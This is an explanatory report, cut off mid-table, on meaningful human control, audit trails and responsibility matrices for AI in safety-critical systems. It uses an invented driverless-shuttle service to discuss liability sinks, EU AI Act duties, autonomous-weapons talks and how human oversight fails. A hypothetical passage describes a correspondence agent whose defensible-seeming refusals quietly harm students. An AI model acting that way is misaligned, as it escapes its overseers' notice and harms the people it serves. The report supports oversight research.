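# Human control, audit trails and responsibility matrices for AI in safety-critical systems

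## What the three tools are and the problem they are meant to solve

Software that has learned its behaviour from data now steers vehicles, advises doctors and helps to select military targets. When it contributes to an injury, the people who trained it, bought it, approved it or were watching it at the time may all have had a part. Someone then has to establish which of them must answer for the harm, and to whom. Three tools are meant to settle this in advance. Meaningful human control is the requirement that a system responds to the relevant human reasons and that its behaviour can be traced to people able to answer for it. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what the system and the people around it did. A responsibility matrix is a table of tasks and roles, most commonly in the format called RACI.

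The tools matter most for safety-critical systems, such as braking controllers, whose failure can injure people or damage the environment. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, describes how the makers and operators of such a system usually write a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A regulator or independent assessor then reviews it. An acceptably safe system still carries some risk, so some injuries will happen even when everyone has worked carefully. There may be no one to blame for such an injury, but it still needs to be explained.

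### Five shuttles and one supervisor

To make the question concrete, this report uses an invented city service as an example throughout. Its figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Five driverless shuttles carry passengers around a city centre. From a control room, one remote supervisor can view any shuttle's cameras, approve a manoeuvre when the driving software requests it, and order a stop. A maker builds the shuttles and trains the software. An operating company buys them, runs the service and employs the supervisor. A city authority licenses the service and pays the operating company under a contract, but has no contract with the maker. If the supervisor divides each hour evenly among the shuttles, each one is watched for 12 minutes and drives unwatched for the other 48.

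One November evening, a shuttle turning at a junction hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. The driving software had classified her as a fixed object until it was too late to brake. The supervisor was watching the cameras of another shuttle, where a passenger had fainted. Three weeks earlier, a manager at the manufacturer had released a software update despite test results that showed poorer recognition of cyclists at dusk. In this hypothetical case, national law makes the operating company compensate anyone its shuttles injure, whoever was at fault.

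### Four meanings of "responsible"

The question of who is responsible for the broken leg has several correct answers, because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sorted them in 1968, and later writers have largely worked from his list. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, summarizes the four varieties he distinguishes as "your job, your doing, your liability, your fault". In the cyclist's case, the answer is different for each.

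| Sense | Meaning | Answer after the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Role responsibility | Having the task | The supervisor, whose job included stopping a shuttle in danger |
| Causal responsibility | Having contributed to the outcome | The driving software, among other causes |
| Legal responsibility | Being liable for the outcome in law | The operating company, under the assumed national law |
| Moral responsibility | Deserving blame or praise | The manager who released the update knowing the test results |

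The words "among other causes" matter because *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts an actor as causally responsible if it was one cause of the outcome, whether or not it was the main one. Under the test it suggests, a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. For example, the cyclist's presence at the junction, the software's misclassification of her and the absence of a stop order together suffice for a collision. If the supervisor had ordered a stop in time, the other two conditions would not have been enough. The supervisor's inaction is therefore a cause, as are the misclassification and the release of the update that led to it.

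Porter and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible in the full sense only if they were a cause, could practically have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. The manager meets all of these conditions. The supervisor, with a sick passenger on another screen, probably could not practically have chosen otherwise. The person with the task can therefore be different from the person who deserves the blame, and an inquiry that stops once it has found the person with the task may well blame the wrong one.

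In this scheme, software can have a task and can be a cause of harm. It cannot be liable, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot deserve blame either, because it cannot choose to act differently. "The algorithm was responsible" can therefore be true in the sense that the software had the task or was a cause of the harm, but an inquiry into liability or blame has to examine people and organisations.

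The senses are less tidy in law than the table suggests. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability. This is true in the tort of negligence, where the claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. But a court can also make an employer pay for an employee's negligence, which lawyers call vicarious liability. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) therefore note in *What's my role?* that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the outcome. The moral sense is contested too. In their later paper, Ryan and colleagues replace blame with answerability. On this view, an engineer is morally responsible for a decision if others may properly ask her to justify it, and whether she deserves blame depends on the reasons she gives. They made the change partly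 because safety engineers try to maintain a "just culture", in which people report mistakes without fear, and found talk of blame too condemnatory for that.

### Accountability as a relation

Accountability differs from all four senses, and it is the main purpose of the tools. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament, employer or professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, where people used "accountability" for almost anything good, and he wanted a meaning narrow enough to check whether a given body was accountable.

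Under his definition, consequences must be possible, but the forum need not impose any. They may also come from another body, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to act. Publishing information does not meet the definition, because the public at large is not a specific forum with the power to ask follow-up questions.

Applying the definition to the cyclist's case shows that nobody may ever have to explain the update, which we would miss if we asked only who pays. The supervisor must explain himself to the operating company, which can dismiss him, and the operating company must explain itself to the city, which can end the contract. But the maker's manager owes the city nothing, and whether the operating company can demand an explanation from the maker depends on what it wrote into the purchase contract. The cyclist is still compensated, because the law makes the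 operating company pay regardless of fault.

An accountability gap exists when no one can be made to explain themselves and face consequences for a harm. Philosophers more often discuss a responsibility gap, the narrower case in which nobody can fairly be blamed. The manager clearly deserves blame, so the collision leaves no responsibility gap, but it could still leave an accountability gap if no one can be made to answer for the decision that mattered most.

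### Why the answer is hard to find

Part of the problem predates AI. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands": so many individuals and groups contribute to what a large organisation does that it is difficult, even in principle, to determine who is responsible for the result. As a result, some people unfairly escape blame and others are wrongly blamed. Machine learning involves even more contributors. In their 2024 paper, Ryan and colleagues list training data that several organisations may have gathered and cleaned, open-source software libraries, and cloud services that store the data and run the training. The shuttle maker may never have met the people who labelled its pictures of cyclists. Ryan and colleagues think it infeasible to document every decision in such a chain that could affect safety, and propose modelling the main relationships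 instead.

Learned components raise a separate problem, classically stated in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Ordinarily, a manufacturer's manual sets out what a machine will do. An operator who follows the manual can predict the machine's behaviour and so takes on responsibility for it, but if the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Control justifies each of these assignments. The arrangement fails when a machine changes its own rules while running, because nobody can write a manual that predicts what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this, since the lift had altered its own settings. Matthias concludes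 that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Philosophers still dispute whether the gap is real, and only part of the argument applies to a shuttle service. The lift keeps learning after delivery, but if the shuttle maker freezes its software before each release, it can at least test the version that will be on the road. The manager in the example had such test results and ignored them. Even with frozen software, nobody can write a complete specification of the task. Ryan and colleagues give the example of recognising road signs in typical British weather and light, which is easy to state but very hard to turn into a test that covers every scene a vehicle will meet. A maker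 can therefore follow good practice in full and still be surprised. Good practice is also less clearly defined than for conventional software, since engineers have reached little consensus on how to develop safe machine learning.

The remaining difficulty is that the person nearest to the machine may be blamed for system behaviour they could not control. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) calls such a person a liability sink, after the heat sink, the piece of metal that draws unwanted heat out of a device. Its example is a doctor whose software recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and may doubt her own judgement because the recommendation differs from it. National Health Service guidance in England still leaves the final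 decision, and potentially the legal accountability, with her.

The doctor is also the easiest party to sue. A patient who sues the software company under product liability law has to identify and prove a defect in an opaque system, which takes expensive experts. A patient who sues the doctor needs much less evidence, and the hospital is vicariously liable and can pay the damages. This is a legal argument about England and Wales rather than a count of court cases, and Lawton, a hospital doctor, lists himself under competing interests as "a potential liability sink". The same reasoning applies outside medicine. Lawton and colleagues point to Tesla collisions in which the Autopilot driver-assistance system gave up control less than one second before the first impact. That is too late for a driver to do anything, but the driver would probably still be liable under a fault-based system.

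In the best-known real case, a test vehicle of the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver had been negligent, but they object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures further up the chain. Because she was partly at fault, she was not purely a liability sink, but blaming one person can also leave others unaccountable. Writers use the term "moral crumple zone" when the burden is moral rather than legal. The operator absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, because a failure to intervene is the easiest part of an accident to see.

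### What each tool contributes

Meaningful human control concerns the power to act. The phrase became common in the 2010s, when campaigners and governments debated how much say a person must keep over an attack by an autonomous weapon. Researchers have since applied it to vehicles and medicine. They usually divide it into two parts, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing means that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands it and can fairly be held responsible for it. For the shuttles, having a person in the control room is therefore not enough. If the supervisor gets a warning half a second before a collision, or has four other vehicles to watch, his presence adds very little safety, even though the accident report can name him.

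An audit trail supplies the evidence. The idea comes from bookkeeping, as does accountability itself. Bovens retells the political scientist Melvin Dubnick's account of how William I, in 1085, required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, and how by the early twelfth century the crown ran centralised audits with account-giving twice a year. The equivalent for a shuttle is a record of what its sensors registered, how the software classified it, which software version was running, what the supervisor's screen displayed, and what he pressed and when. This record makes it possible to reconstruct how the system was working at a given time, which engineers call traceability. Without it, if the maker says that the supervisor ignored a warning and the supervisor says that none appeared, a court has to choose between them. Records give a forum something to ask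 about, but accountability as Bovens defines it also requires the forum itself and a duty to answer it, which records don't create.

The responsibility matrix supplies the named person. RACI is a project-management format that marks who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. In the shuttle service, one row might be "approve a software update for use on public roads". To fill in that row, the maker and the operating company would have had to decide whether the operating company had any say. Ryan and colleagues report that when safety engineers document responsibility at all, they typically use this format, which Ryan and colleagues consider inadequate for AI. A matrix assigns high-level tasks such as "prepare the safety case", but it does not capture a long supply chain for data and models or establish legal liability. Of the four senses of responsibility in the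 table above, it records only role responsibility.

A responsibility matrix can also do harm on its own. If it holds a control-room supervisor accountable for preventing collisions he cannot prevent, it formally makes him a liability sink. Porter and colleagues require that any task given to a person be practically achievable with the capabilities and support that person has. Whoever fills in the matrix therefore has to know what the supervisor can do, and only a record can establish afterwards whether he had the chance to do it.

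### Provider, deployer and the dates in EU law

Two of the parties in the example have defined roles in EU law, provider and deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the EU's general law on AI, contains the current definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. The shuttle maker is a provider and the operating company is a deployer. The operating company would also become a provider if it commissioned its own driving software and ran it under its own brand. The city authority is neither while it only licenses and pays, but it would be a deployer if it took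 over the control room. The supervisor is an employee acting under the deployer's authority.

The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems and do not apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the original date as 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act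 does not cover AI for exclusively military purposes, such as targeting systems.

The shuttles fall under a further exception that a buyer could easily miss. The Act lists EU approval rules for motor vehicles separately, in Section B of Annex I, and most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly to AI in those products. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements, including record-keeping and human oversight, into account when it writes the detailed rules for vehicles. The December 2027 date therefore does not apply to the shuttles, though it could well apply to AI that controls the traffic lights along their route. A city that wants usable records from its shuttles, and a supervisor with the means to intervene, has to look to vehicle law and its own contract.

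## Deciding what human control must mean for a given system

Suppose the city authority's contract requires only that the shuttles remain "under meaningful human control". After an accident, the operating company can point to the supervisor in the control room and claim it complied. The city can answer that he watches each shuttle for only 12 minutes an hour, and nothing in the contract would settle the dispute. A testable clause has to name the people whose control counts, state what they must be able to change, and describe what an inspector would have to see to fail the service.

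### The phrase and the weapons negotiations

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025). By the next year it was a central theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The word "meaningful" was a response to a weaker rule, common in armed forces, that requires only that an operator be "in the kill chain". Critics found this too loose because the operator has little time, sees only part of the situation, and tends to accept whatever the system proposes (*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*).

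The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At its latest review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states agreed to keep working for two years but did not commit to binding rules. A group of government experts will develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate". It was replaced with "develop" according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and with "elaborate" according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

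The convention decides by consensus among its 128 parties, so a few objectors can stop the rest. About 100 countries backed binding rules on a short timetable, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening treaty negotiations. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots had proposed the same, asking for a one-year mandate in a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published before the conference. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

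Opponents of new rules argue that international humanitarian law already applies to these weapons and is adequate. It obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The Los Angeles Times report gives a plainer motive, that the leading developers of such weapons want fewer restrictions. The number of states on each side depends on the proposal. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against.

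An army or a city cannot take a definition of human control from treaty law before 2028, and may not be able to then. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot "meaningfully" control, so a weapon's legality would depend on what "meaningfully" means. Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous. According to The Seattle Times' *Group: US, Russia block consensus at ‘killer robots’ meeting*, experts from dozens of countries accepted a non-binding list of possible principles in 2018, one of which is the more basic point that accountability cannot pass to machines.

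### Tracking and tracing

The most influential account of meaningful control comes from philosophy. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons for and against acting and is their own. The paper sets two similar conditions for a system of people and machines. Tracking corresponds to responding to reasons, and tracing corresponds to owning the process.

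*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) compares tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. A test for tracking therefore needs one change that should matter and one that should not. For the shuttles, the tester first chooses a person or body and one of its reasons, such as the operating company's reason not to injure cyclists. She places a fixed object of a cyclist's size beside a junction at dusk and records how the shuttle turns. Then she replaces the object with a cyclist who is about to cross, changing nothing else. If the shuttle tracks the reason, it now gives way. Finally, she changes the colour of the cyclist's jacket, and the shuttle should behave as before. In the November collision, the shuttle treated a cyclist as it would have treated a fixed object, so it did not track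 the reason not to injure cyclists.

Tracking concerns whether a machine's behaviour varies with its controller's reasons and goals. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classical control engineering, which concentrates on how well the controller's commands act on the machine. A strong causal link between person and machine is not enough for tracking. A stop button that works within a tenth of a second gives the supervisor such a link, but it does not affect whose reasons the shuttle follows while he is not watching it.

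Reasons also differ in how close they are to the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes up Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, such as the reason to brake now, and distal reasons, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A shuttle could yield correctly to every pedestrian and still take a route past a school at closing time to save two minutes. It would then track the proximal reasons but miss a distal one, and an inspector who tested only its braking would not notice this.

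In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) divides the understanding that tracing requires into a technical part and a moral part. At least one person must know what the system can and cannot do, and must also understand that others may hold them responsible for its behaviour. An engineer who knows the software's weaknesses but believes that only the operating company answers for accidents lacks the moral part, while the technical part is missing in a director who signs for the software but cannot name one of its weaknesses.

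A system can meet either condition without the other. An automatic gate at a shuttle stop that closes 20 seconds after it opens, even on a passenger, would fail tracking. It would still pass tracing if the engineer who designed it understood it completely and accepted responsibility for it. A driving module that gave way to cyclists, pedestrians and ambulances in every test would pass tracking, as far as it has been tested. But if the maker bought it from a supplier that has since closed and left no documentation, and nobody at the maker or the operating company could say when it was likely to fail, the service would fail tracing.

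Pressing "approve" does not by itself satisfy either condition. Suppose the shuttles send the supervisor 60 requests an hour, each of which reads "Pass stationary vehicle?", and he answers within three seconds. An inspector secretly adds 20 requests that the supervisor ought to refuse because a cyclist is approaching in the other lane. He refuses one of these, and he also refuses one in 20 of the harmless requests. He refuses at the same rate whether or not there is a reason to, so his refusals add nothing to the shuttle's tracking. Pressing the button doesn't give him any understanding of the software either, so it doesn't establish tracing. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe such approval as a "veneer of human oversight" on an automated process. His approval can be more than a veneer if he sees what he needs to see, has time to judge it, and can make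 the shuttle do something else.

The original paper also required that a system respond to moral reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", as quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians. The fact that a shuttle service has injured nobody so far does not show that it meets this condition.

### From two conditions to four properties

An engineer can't work out what to build from the two conditions alone. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers, ethnographers and designers, proposed four properties to help fill this gap. They developed the properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with two imagined cases, an automated car and a hiring system that scores video interviews. The properties are therefore reasoned proposals, not backed by a trial showing that systems built to them cause less harm or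 leave fewer people unaccountable.

One property is a defined moral operating domain. Car makers already specify an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and traffic in which their automation is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add where and for what purposes people ought or ought not to use it. A shuttle may be able to cross a hospital forecourt where patients move slowly and unpredictably, but the city may still decide that it should not. Engineers can enforce some of these boundaries with geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a mapped area. Moral boundaries stay blurred because people disagree about them, so people must decide when the system may depart from them.

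The people and the software also need compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call shared representations. The dangerous failure occurs when a driver believes the car is in control while its software is set to leave control to the driver. In the control room, the same failure occurs if the supervisor thinks a shuttle waits for his approval when it actually proceeds after ten seconds without a reply. Designers must also decide how much the software needs to represent. It may only need to register a pedestrian's position and direction, or it may also need to estimate her age and intentions.

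The property with the most direct use in a contract concerns ability and authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from Flemisch and others a rule that one can write as an inequality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should answer only for what he has the authority to control, and should have authority only over what he is able to control. The supervisor has authority to stop any of the five shuttles at any time. If no alarm alerts him, he can use that authority on a given shuttle only while he is watching it, which is 20% of the time. A contract that makes him responsible for preventing collisions all day gives him more responsibility than he is able to meet and makes him a liability sink. The city can fix this by giving him fewer shuttles or better alarms, or by reducing his responsibility and assigning the rest to the maker and the operating company.

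The last property links each action of the software to the decisions of people who are aware of their responsibility. The link has to work in both directions. A manager who signs off on an update should know then that he will answer for how the shuttles respond to cyclists at dusk, and an investigator looking into the broken leg should be able to find his signature easily. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than tracing originally did, but they want it because an investigator cannot inspect an understanding that exists only in someone's head.

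They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, even together. A system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, so an inspector has a clear reason to fail it. The standard for passing is less clear because every property comes in degrees, and they leave the question of how much is enough to case-by-case analysis. The buyer therefore has to set the thresholds. Passing also doesn't make a service ethical, because people can knowingly direct a well-controlled system towards bad ends.

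Calvert covers some of the same ground from a transport engineer's side. He reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts on related concepts, and arrived at nine principles. Two of them are tracking and tracing themselves, and a third, joint control by people and machines, overlaps with shared representations and with ability and authority. The other six are:

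- a distinction between people close to the operation and people at a distance from it
- a view of the system as a whole, including its organisations
- use of the concept for both design and evaluation
- continuing improvement of the technology and of the people
- involvement of a broad range of stakeholders
- redundancy, meaning a fallback if the main form of control fails

The main advantage of Calvert's procedure over the four properties is that it searches more widely for the people who control a system. A buyer applying it to the shuttles would first list the parts of the system, then the people close to the driving, then those at a distance. The supervisor is on the border between the two groups, since he is remote but can intervene directly. The maker's engineers, the people who train supervisors, the licensing officials and the city's voters all influence the shuttles from further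 away. In the tracing step, the buyer would ask how each of them exerts control and whether they have the knowledge to do it. The final step, examining how the technology responds to their reasons, is the least developed, because Calvert places the technical design that would make a system track reasons outside the scope of the work. A buyer can use Calvert's principles to find the people who belong in the contract, and the four properties to decide what to demand of them.

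### Control and oversight

A contract also has to distinguish control, the power to change an outcome, from oversight, the practice of watching and reviewing. Manheim and Homewood observe that laws and standards often use the two terms interchangeably, and they count the EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, among the texts that leave the terms unclear. In their scheme, control acts before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight detects failures, corrects them or gives people an incentive to avoid future ones, and it mostly happens afterwards or at the level of management and policy. Oversight can prevent harm only by triggering some form of control. For example, if a reviewer discovers that a shuttle's software misreads cyclists at dusk, the discovery protects nobody until someone withdraws the software.

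Calvert describes three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for autonomous weapons, and the city has corresponding choices. People can decide every critical event, monitor the system throughout and intervene when needed, or confine it in advance to a "box" of permitted operation. The table adds later review to these arrangements and classifies them using Manheim and Homewood's distinction.

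| Arrangement | Shuttle example | Control or oversight | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each action | The supervisor must approve before a shuttle passes a stopped van | Control, if he can judge in time and his refusal takes effect | Routine approval, poor information, too many requests |
| Human supervision | He watches the cameras and can order a stop | Oversight, which becomes control when he intervenes | Harm that develops faster than he can notice and react |
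| Control by design | The software cannot exceed 25 km/h or leave the mapped streets | Control | Situations that the designers did not foresee |
| Review afterwards | A safety team studies near misses each month | Oversight | Failures that nobody detects, harm that nobody can undo |

The boundary between control and oversight depends partly on what one counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. If the inspector is part of the system, his rejections are part of its control, but if he is outside it, he is overseeing the line. They treat the choice as a management decision that the organisation should record. Their scheme is unclear about human supervision, which they call "active oversight" even though it takes place in real time and can prevent harm. For the city, the label matters less than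 whether a stop order can arrive in time to prevent an injury.

They also suggest a rough measure for cases where nothing better exists, which is to multiply coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose that hazards are spread evenly over time, that the supervisor notices 90% of those on the shuttle he is watching, and that his stop order prevents harm in 80% of the cases he notices. His coverage is 20%, so he prevents

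0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.144

or about 14 in every 100 hazards that the software does not handle itself. An alarm that switches his screen to the right shuttle for half of the hazards he would otherwise miss raises coverage to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60 and the product to 0.432, or about 43 in 100. But if the alarm relies on the same software that drives the shuttle, it stays silent when the software mistakes a cyclist for a fixed object. For the failure that caused the November collision, the figure is still 14.

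Manheim and Homewood therefore want a developer or deployer to argue, risk by risk, that each safeguard is sufficient, and they offer a form for doing so. They do not accept the mere statement that a human is in the loop as evidence. An entry for the supervisor's stop order might say that one person uses it during operation to prevent collisions, that it works only when he has the right shuttle on his screen in time to act, and that it fails when his attention is elsewhere or the connection drops. The entry would also set a review date. A change of use requires a new argument. For example, pulling over and waiting for instructions may be safe when an adult passenger can report a fault, but not if the company starts using the shuttle to carry unaccompanied parcels.

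### Objections to the concept

The most common complaint about the phrase "meaningful human control" is that it has too many meanings. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes it as still relatively vague and contested among lawyers, and Liu and Xu find wide agreement on the ideal but disagreement about practice. According to Calvert, the engineer Mary Cummings goes further. Because people make mistakes when they work with automation, and automation does some tasks better, she would have designers decide where control should lie and then certify the system for those tasks. Calvert replies that a certifier is another person who influences the system from a distance, so certification is part of tracing. This reply is not fully convincing, because a certifier who approved the shuttle's design last year cannot respond to anything it does today. Certification is also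 difficult because engineers have no established methods for testing such systems rigorously.

A vague definition of human control is a bigger problem in a treaty than in a contract. The parties to the weapons convention need a definition that 128 states will accept, whereas the city, the operating company and the maker only need to agree on the people, reasons and tests for five shuttles.

Tracking also does not settle whose reasons count, a deeper objection that Baum and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp. He argues that a system should track the reasons people ought to act on, rather than those that actually motivate them. An operating company eager to save money, for example, may not be motivated by a good reason to slow down. But some good reasons apply to everyone. The maker, the operating company, the city and any passer-by all have reason to want the cyclist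 unhurt. If the shuttle tracks that reason, its behaviour does not show which of them is in control, and so cannot show who is responsible.

Baum and colleagues answer that reasons attach to roles. The head of a research group has reasons to protect time for students that a stranger does not have, because supervising them is part of her job. In the shuttle case, the maker has a duty to release software that recognises cyclists, and the operating company has a duty to keep the shuttles off streets where they perform badly. Each role makes a particular person responsible for acting on the general reason. Baum and colleagues accept that their theory therefore applies only when someone holds such a role.

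The answer works for attributing responsibility, but it depends heavily on whoever draws up the roles. The cyclist has no role in the service, so her interests count only through duties that the contract gives to others. Roles can also conflict, as when the operating company has to keep to the timetable and the city has to protect schoolchildren. Tracking doesn't determine which duty comes first, so the contract must rank them, and the people affected should have a say in the ranking.

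Both conditions are harder to meet with software agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal without asking permission for each. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a researcher's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. Every meeting it declines is defensible on its own, because the slot is taken or the topic is marginal. But over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students, whose requests tend to come at short notice. The agent tracks the proximal reasons but misses the distal one. Tracing is also harder, because there is no single moment at which a person understands and endorses what the agent is about to do. If the researcher approves each step, she loses the benefit of delegating, but if she reviews only totals, she may not notice the pattern until after the harm has occurred.

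Baum and colleagues propose moving most of the human work to before and after the agent acts. The person responsible writes down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. Afterward, she inspects what the agent did and revises the document. Baum and colleagues concede that the document has no effect unless some technical mechanism makes the agent respond to it. Their proposal is philosophical, and its example of a secretary is hypothetical. Manheim and Homewood are less hopeful about the systems it is meant for. They warn against treating either control or oversight as sufficient for many proposed autonomous systems, especially those whose risks nobody can list in advance.

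A shuttle that follows mapped streets is a much narrower system, but it can show the same pattern. Suppose the dispatch software skips a stop whenever a shuttle is running late. Each decision may be reasonable, but the skipped stop may nearly always be the one outside a care home, where passengers board slowly. Testing single manoeuvres would not reveal this pattern.

### A control requirement for the shuttles

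The city can now replace "under meaningful human control" with clauses that an inspector can test. The thresholds below are assumed for this example, and a real buyer would set them based on the risks on its own streets.

| The contract requires | The inspector checks it by | The service fails if |
|---|---|---|
| An order of priority: the safety of people in and around the shuttle, then emergency vehicles, then access for disabled passengers, then punctuality | Staging conflicts, such as a late shuttle behind a slow cyclist | The lower priority wins |
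| A domain: named streets, at most 25 km/h, only in light and weather that the maker has tested, never the hospital forecourt | Directing a shuttle towards each boundary | It crosses one |
| Tracking: shuttles give way to cyclists in every permitted condition | Running 300 varied scenes for each condition, including dusk | It fails to give way in any scene |
| A supervisor who answers only for a shuttle that he is watching or that an alarm has shown him, with time to act | Sending requests that he should refuse among ones he should approve | He approves both kinds at similar rates, a refusal has no effect, or a shuttle proceeds without an answer |
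| Tracing: one named person at the maker and one at the operating company who know the software's limits and accept in writing that they answer for using it | Interviewing both | Either cannot describe a known weakness |
| A link from every shuttle action to the human decisions behind it | Choosing actions at random and asking who decided what | Nobody can name the person |
| A monthly review of patterns, and new tests after any change of software, route or use | Comparing skipped stops and delays across districts | A review is missing, or a change went live untested |

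The test uses 300 scenes because a shuttle that fails to give way in 1% of scenes would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent ones. If the shuttle passes them all, the city can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate under those conditions is below 1%. That rate may still be too high for a busy junction. Passing 3,000 scenes without a failure would lower the limit to about 0.1%. These figures apply only to scenes like those tested, so somebody other than the maker should choose the test scenes.

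These clauses would probably have kept the November update off the road at dusk. If its poorer recognition made the shuttle fail to give way in 3% of dusk scenes, the update would have had about a one in 9,000 chance of passing all 300. The maker would have had to repair the software or remove dusk from the permitted domain. If the shuttle had run anyway, the two people who had signed for the software would have been questioned about the collision. The supervisor would not have had to answer for it, because he was watching another shuttle and no alarm had called him away from it.

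The supervisor's clause still contains the words "with time to act", and the operating company cannot derive the number of seconds from any theory of control. It has to measure how long a person in the supervisor's position takes to notice a hazard, understand it and stop the right shuttle.

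## Designing and testing the supervisor's role

The operating company has to decide what it wants the supervisor to do before it measures anyone's reactions. The supervisor could prevent collisions, approve manoeuvres, help shuttles that are stuck, or do all three. These tasks need very different amounts of time and attention, and simple arithmetic shows that nobody can reliably prevent collisions from a control room.

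### What the supervisor needs

Supervisors can prevent harm only if they have time to act, see the information they need, know what to do, have the authority to do it, and are not too busy. Lacking one of these can make the others useless, as when a skilled supervisor with full authority gets a warning too late to act on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds in some safeguards and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, who chooses the supervisors.

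| Need | For the shuttle supervisor | In the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough seconds to notice, decide and act before harm occurs | He must be able to intervene or stop the system in a safe state, but the Act gives no number of seconds |
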